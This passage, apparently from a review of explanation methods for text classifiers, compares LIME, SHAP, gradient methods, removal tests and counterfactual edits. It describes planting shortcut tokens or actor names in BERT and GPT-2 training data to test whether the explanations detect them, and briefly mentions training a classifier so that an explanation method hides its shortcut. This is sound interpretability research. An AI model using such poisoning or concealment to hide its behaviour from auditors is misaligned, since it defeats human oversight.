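Explanations may also divide the text differently. LIME usually gives one score to all occurrences of a word, while a gradient method gives a separate score to each token at each position. Comparing the two requires combining the scores of a word's tokens. If the two tokens of "sponsorship" score +0.3 and −0.2, the word scores +0.1 when they are added and +0.3 when the larger is used. Another word with a score of +0.2 would rank above "sponsorship" under the first rule and below it under the second.

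The image results in Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods may depend heavily on the units they score. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of an image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs differ in method as well as in unit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the units.

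Two methods that track each feature's effect equally well can still rank the features differently if they use different baselines. The simulation by Koenen and Wright also included a variable with a mean of 0, which added its own value to the outcome, as the variable with a mean of 2 did. If their values in one case are 0.5 and 2.1, a baseline of zero gives scores of 0.5 and 2.1, but using the means as the baseline gives 0.5 and 0.1, which reverses the order. Yet the second variable's scores under the two baselines always differ by exactly 2, so they correlate perfectly across many cases.

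Koenen and Wright found the same contrast on COMPAS. When they ranked the features within each case, the methods disagreed, as Krishna and colleagues had also found. When they compared one feature's scores across all the cases, most of the methods correlated strongly, except those based on plain gradients, which measure sensitivity rather than dividing the prediction among the features.

Baselines may cause less of the disagreement on text than in Koenen and Wright's simulations, where no variable's effect depended on another's value. Words often interact, as "not" and "bad" do, and methods can then differ even when they share a baseline.

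Methods also define the absence of a word differently. Some delete the word, some replace it with a placeholder, and some average over the words that could plausibly have stood there. In a news story that mentions "Wall Street", deleting "Street" might lower the probability of the business class. But a method that fills the gap with likely words would nearly always put "Street" back, so the word would appear to have almost no effect. Sarpong and Commey point out that these definitions lead to different SHAP values unless the features are independent, which neighbouring words rarely are.

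LIME and KernelSHAP can delete words in the same way and still disagree, because they give the shortened copies different weights. For a text with d distinct words, KernelSHAP weights a copy that keeps s of them by

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of d. The formula is symmetric, so a copy that has lost one word counts exactly as much as a copy that has only one word left. At LIME's default setting for text, with 44 distinct words, a copy with one word missing has a weight of 0.999 and a copy with one word left has a weight of 0.003. LIME's coefficients therefore depend mostly on copies close to the original, while KernelSHAP's also depend on fragments of a few words.

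KernelSHAP also requires its linear model to match the classifier exactly on the full text and on the empty one. This can reverse the signs of the word scores, as it does for the "not bad" review. The exact SHAP values are +0.35 for "not" and +0.05 for "bad", which add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the review (0.9) and for an empty text (0.5). LIME's usual sampling, which never includes the full review, gave −0.1 and −0.4 for the same classifier.

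Sampling noise is the only cause here that more computation can remove. It affects the ranking most where scores are nearly tied, as they are for most words in a text. Suppose the true scores of two words differ by 0.01 and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. One run will put the words in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and two runs of the same method will disagree about the order about 36% of the time.

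Krishna and colleagues used 500 altered copies of each text for LIME and KernelSHAP, after checking that more copies did not change the scores significantly. For COMPAS, KernelSHAP could cover all 128 combinations of the seven features. A text with 44 distinct words has about 18 trillion combinations, so sampling noise may still explain part of KernelSHAP's low correlations on the news texts. The tabular results are consistent with this, because LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the dataset with 128 features, although overall agreement did not change drastically as the number of features rose from 7 to 128. Comparing two KernelSHAP runs with different random seeds would show how much noise alone lowers the correlation.

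Disagreement between two methods can reveal something about the classifier, even when the methods make different choices about absence, baseline or sampling. Sarpong and Commey's claim that such disagreement reflects those choices and not the model is too strong. If each word added a fixed amount to the output regardless of the other words, leave-one-out, exact SHAP, and LIME with enough samples and no penalty would all give that amount, provided they deleted words in the same way. A gap between leave-one-out and SHAP therefore shows that the effects of some words depend on others, as they did for the review with both "superb" and "moving". The gap does not show which method is better.

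On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement on a neural network was similar to, or stronger than, disagreement on logistic regression, a linear model. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so each method is more likely to be wrong in its own way. But the methods could also differ more on a complex model even if each measures its own quantity correctly. The study's agreement measures cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

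### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a later online study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS, a tabular dataset, to predict whether a defendant had a high or low risk score. The researchers had picked cases where the methods disagreed strongly, so the results give little indication of how often conflicts occur.

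In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. If they saw any disagreement, they then chose one of the two to rely on or answered "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of these cases. They preferred KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it and gradient × input in 7.0% of those that involved it.

Their reasons mostly concerned the method's reputation or whether the result looked right. In 33% of the reasons they gave, they preferred a method for its theory, its stability or the date of its paper. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. In another 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were better suited to tabular data, but that reason does not apply to text. On the news classifier, KernelSHAP, their favourite, agreed with the other methods less than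 LIME did.

Intuition can also lead people to reject a useful warning, as could have happened with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and said this could be a sign of bias in the data.

Nineteen of the 25 participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered conflicts between explanations. Seven of these 14 relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two said they would measure how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, but this is 12 of those 14 people, not 86% of all 25.

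## Classifiers trained to rely on a planted word

When explanations of an ordinary classifier conflict, nobody knows the correct ranking of the words. For one sentence from a film review, a BERT classifier's gradient was largest for the name "Eastwood", while gradient × input and LIME gave that name the lowest score. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label could not tell whether this sentence was evidence of it.

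In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) argue for testing explanation methods on cases where the correct answer is known. They plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and then check which methods rank the planted tokens first.

### Planting the shortcut and checking that it took

The experiments used sentences from film reviews (SST), full IMDb reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. An LSTM and a BERT classifier were trained on each dataset with each of three shortcuts. In the simplest, a single token, "#0" or "#1", gives the label. In the "token in context" version, these tokens give the label only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens appear and the first one gives the label.

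The two-token versions imitate shortcuts that occur in practice. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone gives no information about the film.

To make each synthetic example, the researchers took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the shortcut, regardless of the text's content. These examples made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

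The classifiers trained with the shortcut averaged 99.9% accuracy on test texts that all contained it. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by no more than 0.6 points on average.

The checks are more convincing for the single token than for the ordered pair, because a classifier that used only the first token of the pair would also score 100% on the synthetic texts. Training on the original texts with one inserted token should have discouraged this, but neither check rules it out.

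The first of two scores, precision, is the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top one or two places, depending on the size of the shortcut. The second, mean rank, is how far down the list one must read to find all the planted tokens. If two planted tokens come first and ninth, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

### A different winner for each classifier

The table gives precision on SST, IMDb and the Wikipedia comments, in that order. Random rankings of the LSTM's tokens scored 0.10 or less. "Gradient size" is the L2 norm of the gradient. Integrated gradients explains the logit, with a baseline of zero for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 samples and replaces removed words with the unknown-word token.

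| Classifier and shortcut | Gradient size | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, single token | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| LSTM, token in context | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 |
| LSTM, ordered pair | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.79, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |
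| BERT, single token | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.71, 0.99, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 |
| BERT, token in context | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 |
| BERT, ordered pair | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |

Gradient size was nearly perfect on BERT but usually the worst of the four on the LSTM. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

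A method that worked on one type of shortcut did not always work on another. On the LSTM for IMDb, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for the single-token shortcut and 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut. LIME also did worse on two-token shortcuts. Its coefficients understate words that matter only in combination, so other words can outrank them more easily.

Small choices within a method sometimes mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT with the single token in SST, averaging the gradient's coordinates instead of taking their L2 norm lowered the precision from 0.99 to 0.41. For the ordered pair in SST, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the mask token as its baseline, 0.31 with zero and 0.14 with the padding token. For the single token in the Wikipedia comments, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.70 to 0.28.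 Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a difference.

LIME needed more than 100 samples, especially on long texts. For BERT and the ordered pair in IMDb, 1,000 samples raised its precision from 0.44 to 0.70, and 3,000 added almost nothing. Deleting words, as the standard software does, was on average worse than replacing them with the unknown-word token. But for the LSTM and the token in context in the Wikipedia comments, deletion did better (0.96 against 0.85).

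Gradient × input's low scores on BERT appear to come mostly from wrong signs. The single token in IMDb ranked first in 59% of the reviews, but its mean rank was 106, so its average rank in the other 41% must have been about 257, at or near the end of the list for reviews of this length. The method nearly always gave the planted token an extreme score, but often a negative one. Sorting by absolute value, as Krishna and colleagues did, would probably have put it near the top.

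On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision to two decimal places in all nine settings. This may be because BERT normalizes each token's embedding before its first layer, which removes most of the effect of the embedding's overall size. Gradient × input measures the effect of enlarging an embedding slightly, and integrated gradients measures the effect of enlarging it from zero to its full size. Both methods would then measure an effect that normalization mostly removes, and the small effects that remain could determine the sign of the scores.

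### What a second method would have added

A second method helps most when the shortcut is a single token. On the LSTM for the Wikipedia comments, gradient size missed the token in 63% of the texts, and any of the other three methods would have found it. On BERT for SST, gradient × input missed it in 71%, but LIME found it in 98%. A user comparing the two would have seen a clear conflict, since one method often scored the token as strong evidence against the label while the other scored it as strong evidence for it.

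Two weaker methods offer less protection against missing the planted token. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments with a single planted token, gradient × input had a precision of 0.41 and integrated gradients 0.70. Both methods could miss the token in up to 30% of the texts, or in about 18% if they failed independently.

Taking a majority vote among methods can make the result worse. A user might run gradient size, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline on the BERT classifier for SST. Gradient size identifies the single token in 99% of the texts, while the other two each identify it in 29%. If those two rank tokens almost identically, as their matching scores suggest, the majority vote will usually miss the token even though gradient size identifies it.

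When a shortcut depends on two tokens, methods can agree on one and miss the other. For the token-in-context shortcut, with BERT on the Wikipedia comments, LIME and integrated gradients each found only a little over one of the two tokens on average, while gradient size found both almost every time. If LIME and integrated gradients both ranked "#1" first and neither highlighted the other token, the user would conclude that "#1" alone makes the classifier label a comment toxic. Inserting "#1" into another comment would expose the mistake, because the label would probably not change.

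None of the methods that Bastings and colleagues tried worked well for the token in context on the LSTM for IMDb, and no version scored above 0.73. LIME's mean rank was 82, so a user who read only its top ten words would often have missed one of the tokens. Gradient size had a lower precision, 0.50, but a better mean rank, 22. It usually put one token at the top and ranked the other much higher than LIME did.

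Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient size for BERT when the suspected shortcut is a simple combination of tokens. Their results come from a single training run per classifier. The shortcuts were also unusually clean, because the tokens were absent from the original data and always determined the label. Precision and rank don't measure false alarms, so they can't show whether gradient size would also highlight a rare token that the classifier ignored.

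### Actor names in a language-model classifier

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a rarer and more natural shortcut. They turned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into a film-review classifier and inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones. In their main experiments, they did this in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews.

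Swapping names in the test reviews confirmed the effect. The name linked to negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the other name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the classifier misclassified every test review with the misleading name.

They then took 1,000 positive reviews and explained each one twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name. A useful method should give the planted name a clearly larger score than the random name. Unlike precision and rank, this comparison penalizes a method that highlights every name. LIME separated the two groups better than integrated gradients, and about as well as a new method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). HTA left a wider gap between the groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off when the shortcut is unknown.

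HTA first selects the attention heads whose output most strongly favours one label. In each selected head, it multiplies a token's attention weight by how much the token's value pushes towards that label, then adds up these products across the heads. In the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, the same product was a token's contribution to the score. HTA needs one forward pass, while LIME used 3,000.

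With the selected heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names barely changed. This is good evidence that the heads carry much of the shortcut's effect. The comparison with LIME is less conclusive, because Eshuijs and colleagues were testing their own method on the kind of shortcut that had inspired it. They also didn't test gradient size, so it is unclear whether its success on BERT extends to GPT-2.

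Some recent methods for removing shortcuts still use a single attribution method to find them. *DBR* (2025) treats the tokens with the largest integrated-gradients scores as the shortcuts. It ignores the sign of those scores, which may avoid the sign errors seen on BERT. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) flags tokens whose absolute attribution is above the 75th percentile for the text. That rule flags about a quarter of the tokens in any text, even one without a shortcut. A large score shows at most that the classifier relies on a token, and that reliance can be correct, as when a sentiment classifier relies on "superb".

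### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Training data can help distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) first find the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlight the tokens responsible for that influence. If a classifier labels "yo! that's sick" as toxic, the method might retrieve the training example "shut up!" and highlight its exclamation mark. A user can then change the punctuation to test whether the classifier relies on it.

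They tried this on the ratings in IMDb reviews. Replacing the rating in a positive review with 1 and in a negative review with 10 flipped 38% of the predictions, so the classifier used the ratings. Plain gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of the test reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%. The combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, so adding the training data helped only in some versions.

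The combination has a clearer advantage when the shortcut is a relation between words. Classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another often predict that it does when the second sentence reuses words from the first. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so highlighting important words could not reveal the pattern. In the influential training pairs, only some words overlapped. The best combined method ranked an overlapping word first in 80.9% of cases, versus 16.7% for random choice.

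In a user study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns that predicted the label in the training reviews but not in the test reviews. Nine graduate students looked at misclassified reviews and tried to identify the planted words. They could also enter their own texts and see the classifier's output.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
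|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Both kinds combined | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The combined explanation used plain gradients. Students who saw only whole training examples mostly gave up early. Those with the combined explanation did best, but they also spent longer and tried more texts, which may account for part of the difference. The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could also be partly due to chance, because there were nine students and explanations were paired at random with types of planted word.

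### When nobody suspects the shortcut

The students knew there was something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that explanations help much less without that knowledge. They tested only image models, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

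For the hand X-rays with a visible tag, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. Maps from the flawed model scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the gradient method, but maps from the sound model, which did not use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a model was flawed. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

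To imitate an unsuspecting user, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' heat maps on images without the tag. They conclude that these maps did not reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, however, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their scale, so the maps did differ. That difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two sound models would differ. A user with only one model could not make this comparison.

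Their user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among those not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of three kinds of explanation. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought to name.

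Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the information is present in the heat maps but people can't see it. They trained a separate classifier to detect from an integrated-gradients heat map whether the model being explained relied on a planted signal. On models it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for one collection of simple shapes and at least 98.7% of the time for another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second collection, it did almost as well with images from unrelated classes without the signal.

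This only partly answers the objection. The separate classifier had learned from the heat maps of 140 models, half of which relied on the signal it was meant to detect. A person looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have such a set of examples.

Text has some advantages over images because a planted word is visible and can be named. A user who sees "Posting" at the top of an explanation can question it without having suspected it beforehand. Word overlap, like the blurred background, is harder to spot because no single highlighted word reveals it. Detection is harder still when a developer deliberately trains a classifier so that a given explanation method doesn't reveal the shortcut. Sarpong and Commey count such manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods.

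To find the shortcut, a user also has to explain a text that contains it. "Posting" was so common in the newsgroup posts that a handful of explanations would probably include it. If actor names were as rare in new reviews as in the GPT-2 training set, a random sample of 100 reviews would include a planted name only about a quarter of the time. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead start from a validation set of difficult examples and look for tokens that recur in the explanations of those examples. They say the biggest caveat of their approach is that it needs a good validation set, because building one requires some idea of where the classifier might fail.

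## A BERT classifier tested by removing and replacing words

An ordinary classifier has no planted word that an explanation should find, but one can still test the explanation on the classifier itself. If the highlighted words were responsible for the output, removing them should change it, and keeping only those words should preserve it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into measures. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each label. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted category for text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

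comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's output falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words remain. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Two invented classifiers from earlier show how the measures differ. One labels a review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and the other classifies the text "not bad". Their outputs for the full texts are 0.99 and 0.90.

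| Text | Highlighted words | Output without them | Output with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with "superb" and "moving" | "superb" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Review with "superb" and "moving" | both | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| "not bad" | "not" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "not bad" | both | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, "superb" is enough for the prediction but isn't the only evidence for it, so the explanation scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. The last two rows show a weakness of comprehensiveness. Both words of "not bad" matter, yet highlighting both scores lower on comprehensiveness than highlighting "not" alone, because the classifier's output is lower for "bad" alone than for no text at all.

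Attribution methods score every token, so the evaluator has to decide how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also scored randomly ordered tokens, because the size of both measures depends on the classifier. The table gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for the five datasets on which they used BERT feeding into an LSTM and an attention layer.

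| Scores | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Reading comprehension | Common-sense questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.213, −0.079 | 0.223, 0.143 | 0.437, 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.077, 0.064 | 0.124, 0.226 | 0.180, 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.036, 0.052 | 0.080, 0.217 | 0.105, 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058, 0.330 | 0.034, 0.122 | 0.029, 0.081 | 0.072, 0.224 | 0.081, 0.487 |

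LIME scored best on both measures in every dataset. Attention was barely better than random on comprehensiveness, except on film reviews. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the words people had marked and LIME agreed least of the three methods, so the most plausible ranking was not the most faithful by these measures.

LIME has an advantage in this test because both rely on the classifier's outputs for texts with missing words. Its high scores show that it predicts the effects of deletion well, but they are weaker evidence about how the classifier treats complete sentences.

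### Gradients and LIME on three architectures

In a second study, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested more methods and more kinds of classifier. They used BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighbouring words. They trained five copies of each on three tasks: deciding how two sentences relate (e-SNLI), judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets.

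The researchers compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and occlusion, which replaces one token at a time with zeros. They also tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative gradients at certain points in the network. The three gradient methods each produce a list of numbers per token, which they reduced to one score by taking the mean or the L2 norm.

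They scored five properties:

- agreement with words that people had marked
- how well the scores predict the classifier's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by masking tokens
- whether copies of a classifier that process a text similarly also get similar explanations for it
- whether texts that one classifier processes similarly get similar explanations

When all five measures were averaged, a gradient method came first or second for every combination of task and architecture, and LIME came first in two of the nine. But that average mixes plausibility with faithfulness, which did not reliably go together. Atanasova and colleagues warn against using agreement with people to estimate faithfulness.

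For the faithfulness score, they masked the top 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how well the classifier still did its task. A lower score means that performance fell sooner, so the ranking had put more important words first. These are the scores for BERT:

| Order of masking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
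| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| SHAP by sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |

The two L2 versions did best on the short texts. The mean version of gradient × input is the usual dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens in the same order. It was no better than random on sentence pairs and only slightly better than random on tweets. This fits the results with planted words, where gradient × input on BERT often gave the right token a score with the wrong sign. The L2 versions avoid this error because an L2 norm is never negative.

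Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens. But averaging alone does not seem to be the problem, because the plain gradient scored 38.0 on sentence pairs with either the mean or the norm. Averaging may not have lowered the score there because the software had already discarded the signs of the gradient's coordinates, so positive and negative values could not cancel.

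On film reviews, no method clearly beat a random order. The gradient methods' scores varied by about 9 points between the five copies of BERT, so the 0.2-point lead over random is too small to be meaningful. Atanasova and colleagues attribute the poor results to the length of the reviews, which average 835 tokens, while BERT could read at most 512. Reviewers also tend to repeat their verdict in a long review, so masking the most important tenth may leave plenty of evidence for the same label.

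The gradient methods also took much less computation. LIME needed about 750 times as much as the plain gradient to explain BERT's predictions on film reviews.

LIME scored best on both removal tests in ERASER but worse than the L2 gradients in the study by Atanasova and colleagues. ERASER deletes tokens and tracks the probability of the predicted category, whereas Atanasova and colleagues mask tokens and track task performance. The two studies also used different classifiers, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks.

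### When the shortened text is the problem

Removal tests share a weakness with LIME, because both depend on the classifier's output for text unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a classifier labels any heavily masked review "negative", whichever words are missing. Every explanation would then have high comprehensiveness for a positive review and low comprehensiveness for a negative one. Comparing a ranking with a random order corrects for some of this, because both remove the same number of words, but it does not help if removing certain words damages the sentence more than removing others.

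*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) responds with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-ranked features from every example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Incomplete inputs are familiar to the new model because it was trained on them. If it is less accurate than the original model, the removed features carried information that the remaining ones could not replace.

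Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that when a trained classifier's output falls after some words are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. A classifier that had seen such texts in training might respond differently, but it would be a different classifier.

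They see a different problem. On unfamiliar text, a classifier's output may depend largely on the random seed and the model's state before training, whereas people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data. In their example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token and comparing the two outputs. The training data never contained a mask, so the output for the mask depends largely on how training began, and this affects every explanation.

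Retraining solves this problem, but ROAR evaluates a whole set of explanations at once, so it cannot check the explanation of one prediction. It also measures how useful the features are to a new model, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them. In the newsgroup example, retraining without many of the misleading words lowered accuracy on held-out posts by only a few points, because other words could partly take their place. When features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed them all. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias linked to how blurry an attribution map is.

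Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. For each training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the classifiers handled missing words much better. The same classifier can then make the predictions and undergo the removal test. This doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, because retraining would change the classifier being explained.

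How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: deleting the token, replacing its embedding with zeros, inserting a special token, averaging over possible replacement words, and hiding the position from the attention layers. Some methods disturbed the classifier less than others, but training it on incomplete text helped far more than choosing the best method.

They also searched directly for the set of words that scored best on the removal measures, giving every method the same amount of computation. Only their own search procedure, and not LIME or integrated gradients, consistently beat random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best. Random search is much harder to beat than the random orders in the two earlier studies, because it can check each set against the classifier before choosing one.

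A later study shows why the classifier's handling of fragments matters. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They added a penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations. The penalty changed neither fairness nor classification performance, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations got worse for all five random seeds. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect.

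El Kacemi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness. But sufficiency compares the classifier's output for a full document with its output for a fragment, so it would also get worse if the penalty had made the classifier less confident about fragments in general, even if SHAP ranked the words just as well. One way to tell the two causes apart is to measure the sufficiency of randomly chosen words on both classifiers.

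### Five ways to write a counterfactual edit

Replacing words instead of removing them avoids leaving sentence fragments. Some methods do this inside LIME, using a language model to write the samples. A counterfactual edit uses the same idea to compare the original text with a single edited version. Programs that write such edits usually look for the smallest change that flips the label, such as turning "I liked the movie" into "I hated the movie".

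McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five programs that write such edits:

- HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would change the output most. It considers the whole vocabulary and ignores how the result reads.
- CLOSS asks a masked language model for words that would fit each position. It then uses gradients and Shapley values to choose the swaps that move the classifier furthest.
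- Polyjuice is a GPT-2 model trained on pairs of sentences and edited versions. The user gives it a sentence and a code such as "negation", and it writes a new sentence.
- FIZLE-naive instructs a general-purpose language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, to write the edit.
- FIZLE-guided first asks the language model which words are important, then tells it to change as few of them as possible.

MiCE, a 2021 method that they describe but did not test, works like CLOSS. Both find tokens important to the prediction and replace them with plausible alternatives. Polyjuice differs because it learned what edited sentences look like, not what changes a particular classifier's output.

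BERT was trained separately on two datasets: SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. McAleese and Keane took 1,000 examples from each and used three measures. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the label. Similarity is 1 for an unchanged text and falls as more characters are changed relative to the text's length. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the edited text, so a lower value suggests more natural writing.

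Each cell of the table gives the result for SST-2 and then for QNLI.

| Method | Flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96%, 99% | 0.75, 0.95 | 489, 102 |
| HotFlip | 63%, 88% | 0.86, 0.92 | 653, 132 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88%, 42% | 0.70, 0.77 | 277, 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 85%, 26% | 0.72, 0.85 | 312, 80 |
| Polyjuice | 35%, 39% | 0.53, 0.69 | 139, 80 |

CLOSS flipped the label most often on both datasets, but the three methods in which a language model writes the whole text produced more natural sentences. Polyjuice's low perplexity on SST-2 should be treated with some caution because its edits changed the original sentences most, and perplexity was measured with GPT-2, the model Polyjuice builds on.

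GPT-4 Turbo flipped most SST-2 labels but fewer than half of the QNLI labels. McAleese and Keane suggest that on QNLI one cannot always tell which tokens matter without the classifier's gradients. Another possible explanation is that the classifier sometimes wrongly predicts that an edited sentence still answers the question when it no longer does. If the edited sentence does still answer the question, the language model wrote a bad edit. The flip rate counts both cases as failures, and telling them apart requires reading the edits.

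Successful flips also need to be read, because HotFlip may change the label by inserting an odd token that doesn't change the sentence's meaning for a person. Such a flip reveals a weakness in the classifier, but it does not explain why the original sentence got its label.

The two LIME variants from 2025 and 2026 give the language model more guidance. LLiMe uses the classifier's responses, which addresses the guesswork in FIZLE. LIME-LLM rules out near-synonyms when the aim is to reverse a judgement, since such swaps would test almost nothing. But LIME-LLM's evaluation measured agreement with human annotators, so its higher scores do not show that its edits test the classifier better.

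### Testing one LIME coefficient

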